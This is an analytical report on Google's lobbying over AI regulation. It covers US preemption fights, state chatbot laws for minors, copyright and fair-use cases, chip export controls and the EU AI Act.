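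Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Such an order doesn't itself override any state law, as the law firm FKKS (2026) told clients in a spring presentation. It added that the task force had shown no sign of activity so far. In March 2026 the White House released a framework that called on Congress to create a federal standard, but FKKS advised clients not to count on Congress creating one.

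Google's language has become milder. Its 2025 comments asked outright for federal preemption of state AI laws, while its 2026 white paper says the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" where national security is at stake. That wording could still leave room for state laws, and Google does not say which ones should be preempted.

Congress has made more progress on chatbots and children. The CHATBOT Act, from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The bill has passed a Senate committee, and the House has passed a separate bill, the KIDS Act, according to Gluck and Fryc. In its white paper, Google supports federal chatbot rules for minors without endorsing either bill.

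### The 2026 chatbot laws

Trump's order called for a federal standard that would leave state child-safety laws in place. State chatbot laws are therefore among those most likely to survive preemption, so their wording is especially important to Google.

Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), passed in March, is one of the strictest state laws on AI companions, which it defines as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To qualify, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For minors, they must also take steps to stop a companion from claiming to be human, simulating emotional dependence, or making a child feel guilty for leaving. Anyone harmed when an operator breaks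 the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, but with changes that favoured AI companies. Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and the other five became law.

The dates and wording of these bills suggest a source other than Oregon's law, which Transformer treated as their model. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) had its first reading on January 21, four weeks before Oregon's bill passed its first chamber. Several of the bills also regulated a "conversational artificial intelligence service", a term Oregon doesn't use. Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* and the March draft of Hawaii's SB 3001 exempted, in identical words, a feature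 within another application that is not itself a conversational AI service. Legislators in the two states are unlikely to have written that exemption independently.

The exemption would have helped companies that put chatbots inside larger products. It would probably have covered Gemini inside Google Docs, Meta AI inside Instagram and Snapchat's My AI. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency, told Hawaii legislators that it would exempt both Gemini and Meta AI (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). That overstates the effect on Google, because the Gemini app is itself a conversational service. My AI is the most worrying case, because the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, testified that Snapchat pins it to the top of teenagers' chat lists and that children treat it like a friend.

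States dealt with this exemption differently. Georgia's law covers embedded chatbots with no exemption, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* would have kept the exemption only for features that don't simulate emotional companionship and aren't part of a social media platform.

The bills also differed on when a company must treat a user as a child. A 14-year-old might never give an age but ask a chatbot about eighth-grade homework. Oregon's special rules apply if the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and the homework questions might be reason enough. Hawaii's rules require "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", so an operator could say it wasn't certain. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress told Transformer that there was no way to verify a user's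 age without invading privacy. That is a good argument against requiring identity documents, but Oregon's test doesn't require them. Google began estimating American users' ages from their account activity in 2025.

States also differed on private lawsuits. California, Oregon and Washington allow them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The strictest limits in the six bills left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. Companies have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims. But an attorney general needs staff to enforce a technical law. Hawaii's consumer protection office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, but the final Hawaii act contains no such funding.

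### What Google asked for in Hawaii

Google's methods are easiest to see in Hawaii, because the company's representative, Nahelani Parsons, filed three public letters on SB 3001. Each letter supported the bill and asked for amendments. The February letter is in the same file as Aidgentic's, and the March 4 letter is with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). The table compares Google's main requests with the final text, Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026), which Governor Josh Green signed in July.

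| Google's request | Date of letter | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders every three hours instead of every hour | February 10 | Hourly for minors, unless a disclaimer stays on screen |
| No coverage of guests without an account | February 10 | Covers only people with an account or profile |
| No private lawsuits | February 10 | Rules out private lawsuits |
| No coverage of AI built into other products | February 10 | No such exemption, but covers only AI companions |
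| A year to prepare | February 10 | Took effect on signing |
| A narrower definition of targeted advertising | March 4 | No advertising rule |
| Tools for minors and parents to manage screen time and settings | March 24 | Nearly the same wording |

Google had reasonable grounds for some of these requests. It pointed out that Google Maps uses generative AI to suggest places and that Gemini can summarise a document in Google Docs. Neither needs a suicide protocol designed for companions. The advertising request is harder to defend. The bill then barred companies from using minors' personal data for targeted advertising, but Google's definition of targeted advertising would have left out adverts based on activity within a company's own websites and apps. That is a very large exception for a company that owns both Search and YouTube. Google has said since 2021 that it doesn't target adverts at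 under-18s by their interests, so the bill's original rule should have cost it little.

The final definition may help Google more than the exemption it requested. Like Oregon's, it covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Google told legislators that it had built safeguards into Gemini to help prevent it from simulating such a relationship with minors, so the company could argue that the law doesn't apply to Gemini.

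Google wasn't responsible for every change that weakened the bill. An early version barred chatbots from simulating emotional dependence or romance with minors, and Google praised the limits on romantic and sentient personas. Hawaii's attorney general recommended deleting the ban because its vague terms and restrictions on speech might be unconstitutional. The final law omits the ban. In its white paper that June, Google asked for federal rules against promoting emotional dependency in children.

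Google's trade associations were more critical of the bill than the company was. TechNet raised concerns about its limits on advertising, profiling and data collection, none of which are in the final version. NetChoice opposed the bill outright (Bos, 2026, *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*). In Nebraska, Google and one of its associations took similar positions. Google's representative testified for LB 1185 (Nebraska Legislature, 2026, *LB1185*), and CCIA, another association to which Google belongs, compared it favourably with a broader bill that CCIA opposed (CCIA, 2026). Legislators later put the chatbot rules into *Legislative Bill 525* (Nebraska Legislature, 2026), alongside a privacy law for farm data.

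Critics accuse Google of supporting regulation in public while weakening it in private. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists supply the full text of bills and then use proxy groups to make support for them look local. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. Bagchi said he had seen no model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when working with legislators. Advocates also circulate draft laws, including EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, so supplying text would not be improper in itself.

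The matching exemptions are good evidence that the bills had a common source, but they don't show that Google wrote them. There is firmer evidence, in the Hawaii letters, that Google's support for a bill can come with requests that would substantially narrow it. A rival Hawaii bill, HB 1782, which never became law, would have let families sue and restricted techniques that foster emotional dependency.

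## Copyright, chip exports and the EU AI Act

In March 2025, Google filed comments on President Trump's planned AI Action Plan that included its requests on copyright, chip exports and foreign AI rules. Trump had ordered the plan that January, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy received 8,755 responses to its request for advice, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Google's twelve-page response also covered preemption, liability, electricity, research funding, government purchasing, patents and immigration.

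The table compares some of these requests with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which came out in July.

| Google's request, March 2025 | The plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| More power and faster permits for data centres | Sections on both |
| More computing power for researchers | Support for a national programme that shares private companies' computing power and models |
| Federal capacity to test frontier models for national-security risks | A section on such testing |
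| Export controls that leave room for American sales | Exports of American AI to allies, with stronger enforcement of chip controls |
| Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models | No preemption, but limits on funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules |
| Copyright rules that let developers train on public material | No section |
| Easier recruitment of foreign AI experts | No section |

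The overlap is considerable, but it is weak evidence of Google's influence. Most large AI companies wanted more electricity, and Trump had declared an energy emergency seven weeks before Google filed its comments. On copyright, Trump said at the plan's launch that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. His position was very close to Google's, but his remarks didn't change the law, and the courts still had to decide the question.

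### Is training on the public web fair use?

Developers train a model by copying enormous amounts of text and images and adjusting the model until it predicts them well. Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. US law makes an exception for fair use, which courts judge by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original.

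Google argues that training is transformative because a model learns patterns from the works. In *Google at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property*, an August speech in Singapore, Walker (2026) compared a model to students who read novels in a public library, learn how plot twists work and go home to write their own. Walker said that a law requiring a commercial licence for every piece of public training data "would end AI innovation". Google also made a market argument in its 2025 comments, saying that training does not significantly affect rights holders.

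Two federal judges in San Francisco had already disagreed about such analogies. In June 2025 William Alsup, ruling on authors' claims against Anthropic, compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later Vince Chhabria, in a similar case against Meta, rejected the comparison because one person with a model can generate countless competing works. Chhabria's point is stronger. The library analogy supports the idea that learning a style is not infringement, but a student who writes a few novels does not threaten the market for fiction the way a model could.

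Rights holders say they get no fee when a developer trains on their work and may then lose readers or sales to the model's output. There are few enough large publishers, news agencies and record labels for developers to negotiate with them, though Walker is right that nobody could negotiate with the owner of every web page. Google already pays for some content, and reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Google also pointed to paid deals for specialised content in its June 2026 white paper, according to *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* (Southern, 2026).

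Walker described such deals as payment for access to content, and argued that clear copyright exceptions make them easier to negotiate. Exceptions that let Google train on anything public for free would also strengthen its bargaining position, because a publisher could then charge only for what Google can't already reach, such as a private archive or a live data feed.

Outside the US, Google supports text-and-data-mining exceptions, which permit copying for computer analysis. Walker praised those of Singapore, Japan and the EU together, although copyright owners can opt out of the EU's general exception but not Singapore's, which even overrides contracts that forbid the copying. He called a broad right to train with a machine-readable opt-out "the reasonable middle way", a position closest to the EU's rule. In the same speech, he promoted a study of copyright rules and economic growth that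 Google had commissioned from Oxford Economics.

### What the Google-Extended opt-out covers

Google introduced its own opt-out, Google-Extended, in September 2023. To use it, a website's owner adds an instruction to robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers should not visit. Google still crawls the site for its search engine, but doesn't use the pages to train future Gemini models or to supply facts for answers in the Gemini app. Opting out does not affect the site's search ranking.

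Opting out of Gemini training doesn't keep a website's pages out of AI answers in Search, which Google treats as part of the search engine. For years, a newspaper that wanted to stay out of those answers had to either restrict the text previews in its ordinary search results or leave Search altogether. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in the search antitrust case that Google could train its search AI on pages whose owners had opted out of Gemini training.

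Google has since added separate controls. Walker said in Singapore that site owners could use Search Console, Google's tool for managing how a site appears in search results, to decide how their content appears in AI features. These controls address part of the complaint, but a newspaper that opts out must still compete with AI answers drawn from other newspapers. Angela Mills Wade of the European Publishers Council argued in November 2026 that publishers "should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights", according to a Reuters report carried in Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026).

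Robots.txt works site by site, so authors can't use it to protect copies of their books that other people have put online. An opt-out also can't remove what a model has already learned.

Competition law may offer publishers another route. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google unfairly used publishers' content for AI answers. AppleInsider's *Judge gives Google legal permission to steal content for AI summaries* (2026) reports that a US judge dismissed an antitrust case over Google's AI summaries. The headline is wrong, because the judge did not decide whether the summaries infringe copyright.

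### What the courts have decided

As of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that the two San Francisco rulings of June 2025 depended heavily on the facts of each case. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave its final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of market harm, and suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win. The authors later asked him for permission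 to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence. The startup had built a legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes (short summaries of legal points) in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters's victory on September 29, 2026, Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported.

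Madigan (2026) gave the rights holders' reading of the decision in the title *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the ruling as a disservice to fair use. The ruling's reach is uncertain. Google has good reason to distinguish the case because, as Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Ross's tool did not generate text and competed more directly with Westlaw than a chatbot competes with a novel. But Google also has reason to worry, because headnotes are less creative than novels and courts usually protect creative works more strongly. The ruling doesn't bind the courts in California and New York where rights holders are suing Google.

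The New York case began in July 2026, when Hachette, Elsevier, Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over Gemini's training (Katz, 2026, *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*). The publishers allege that Google used works supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). If so, Google's argument about the public web won't cover those works, because supplying a book for sale or search doesn't put its full text on the web.

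Google wants to move the publishers' Gemini suit to California. The judge heard arguments on October 8 and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). An older class action by authors and artists is also pending. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) describes a dispute over who may join it.

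Like Company, a Hungarian website operator, brought a case about Google's Gemini that reached the EU's highest court. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, concluded that the copyright exception for text and data mining permits AI training. But he also thought Gemini could infringe publishers' rights when it reuses an article's wording recognisably or gets around a paywall, according to the Reuters report on Slashdot. Facts alone remain free to use. The court usually follows its advisers but had not yet ruled.

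Szpunar's distinction partly matches Walker's claim that copyright should focus on outputs, but Walker went further and separated the tool from the person who uses it to infringe. That separation makes sense when someone asks a model to copy a famous cartoon character, but it fits news summaries poorly because the user asks an innocent question and Google's system chooses the sources and the words.

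### The French bill on cultural content

French legislators have considered a bill from senator Laure Darcos that would make it easier to prove that a developer trained an AI model on a particular work. Writers who suspect that a model was trained on their books usually can't inspect the training data. Under the bill, a court in a civil case would presume that the developer had used a work once some evidence made this plausible, such as a close imitation in the model's output. The developer could then try to prove that it hadn't used the work, or argue that the use was legal. The bill sets no fee, but it would give developers a strong reason to buy licences.

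The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. La Lettre, a French political news service, reported in *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026) that Google France's managing director, Sébastien Missoffe, planned to meet members of parliament in November and present Google as a partner of the creative sector. The French developer Mistral and the trade association Afnum also opposed the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026).

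A National Assembly committee adopted a compromise amendment to the Darcos bill on November 18 (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day, the full Assembly ran out of time before reaching the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026). Google would have wanted this delay, but the crowded timetable explains it without lobbying.

### Chip exports

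In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits on exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The US and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, had a default limit equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027.
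- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off.

Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could apply for a special status that let them build data centres in second-tier countries without using up those countries' allowances. In return, they had to accept limits on where they put their computing power. An American company had to keep at least half of its advanced chips in the US and at least three quarters in the US and its allies combined, and it could put no more than 7% in any single second-tier country.

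Google told the Trump administration that it supported the rule's security goals but that the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It asked for controls aimed at the most serious risks, quicker export licences, and more money and better technology for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls. Google promised a detailed analysis by the May 15 comment deadline.

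The security case for limits is that a government with enough chips can gain military and surveillance capability. If controls cover only China, Chinese buyers can still get chips from smugglers or use them in data centres in third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The rule was also meant to keep the largest AI projects in countries that could protect them from theft.

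The better enforcement Google requested would help against smuggling, though it would not stop a friendly government from legally building a huge data centre with weak security, which the country limits were meant to prevent. Those limits did risk pushing second-tier countries towards Chinese chips. But "disproportionate burdens" described the rule incompletely, because it also offered America's largest cloud companies a way round the limits on more generous terms than most foreign rivals would get.

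Google also has interests on both sides of export policy. It rents out Nvidia's chips and its own, called TPUs, from data centres around the world. It loses business when limits apply to foreign data centres, but could gain business from limits on selling chips abroad if customers who can't buy chips may still rent them. Google has begun supplying TPUs on a much larger scale, including up to a million for Anthropic under a deal announced in October 2025. US export controls depend on a chip's performance, so they apply to TPUs as well.

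The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Like Google, Nvidia and several foreign governments had objected to it. The administration made agreements with individual governments, including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, rather than setting new worldwide tiers and quotas, and it kept licence requirements for many countries. MeriTalk reported that the administration's Action Plan added "full-stack AI export packages" for allies, which combine hardware, models and software. The packages suit Google well because it sells all three.

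In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% share. A Commerce Department rule set the conditions in January 2026. Google had not requested this policy in its comments. It did not address in them whether American companies should sell such chips to China, so the comments are a poor guide to what Google wants now.

### What Google sought in the EU AI Act

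The AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a few uses and sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which have many uses. When legislators began adding such rules, Google tried to limit what model developers would have to do.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, obtained lobbying papers through freedom-of-information requests. Its 2023 report *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* described efforts by Google and other American companies to keep general-purpose AI out of the high-risk rules. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build the underlying model. Google made the same argument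 about control and responsibility to the White House in 2025.

The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gave Google part of this. If a recruitment firm sells a hiring tool built on Gemini, the firm carries most of the high-risk duties. But Google must document the model, give the firm the information it needs, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold Google later proposed for the FARO. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

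The final AI Act gave Google more duties than the Commission's first draft, though fewer than if the high-risk rules had applied to every general-purpose model. France, Germany and Italy also pushed for lighter rules on such models late in the negotiations, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. Industry therefore had more access than other groups, though the meeting count doesn't show which arguments changed particular clauses.

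### Signing the Code of Practice

The General-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties on models. In February 2025 Walker called a draft "a step in the wrong direction". On July 30, after the Commission had published the final version, Google said it would sign, which Meta refused to do. Walker wrote that the final text was better but that the Act and the Code could still slow AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

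By signing the Code, Google promised to respect robots.txt when it crawls the web, not to get around paywalls, and to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright. It must also give the EU's AI Office a safety report for each model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the market. A delay like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be hard to reconcile with that commitment, although the Code doesn't require developers to publish the full report. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model developers.

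Google's reservations about trade secrets were consistent with what it had told Washington while negotiating with Brussels over the EU's rules. In its March 2025 comments to the US government, Google criticised the EU's disclosure requirements and asked the government to "combat restrictive foreign AI barriers". It also wanted countries to accept safety tests carried out by a developer's home government.

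### The delay to the high-risk rules

In June 2025 the European arm of CCIA, one of Google's trade associations, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act. The following week, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In July a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Walker continued to push for simpler rules, telling an audience in Ireland in February 2026 that EU leaders should streamline regulation and support growth, as Reisinger (2026) reported in *Google's Kent Walker Talks AI, Competition, Digital Regulation*.

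The European Parliament and national governments agreed on the changes in May 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Companies whose systems already generated images or text got a few extra months to mark their output as artificial. The agreement also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

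The Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Civil society groups answered that the EU could finish the standards without weakening people's protection in the meantime. In November 2025, 127 organisations had called the wider package "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The delay leaves people rejected by faulty hiring tools, for example, without the Act's main safeguards for 16 more months.

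The delay benefits Google where it supplies high-risk systems, and it also benefits Google's business customers. But the EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which Google had lobbied hardest to limit. Those duties had applied to new models since August 2025.
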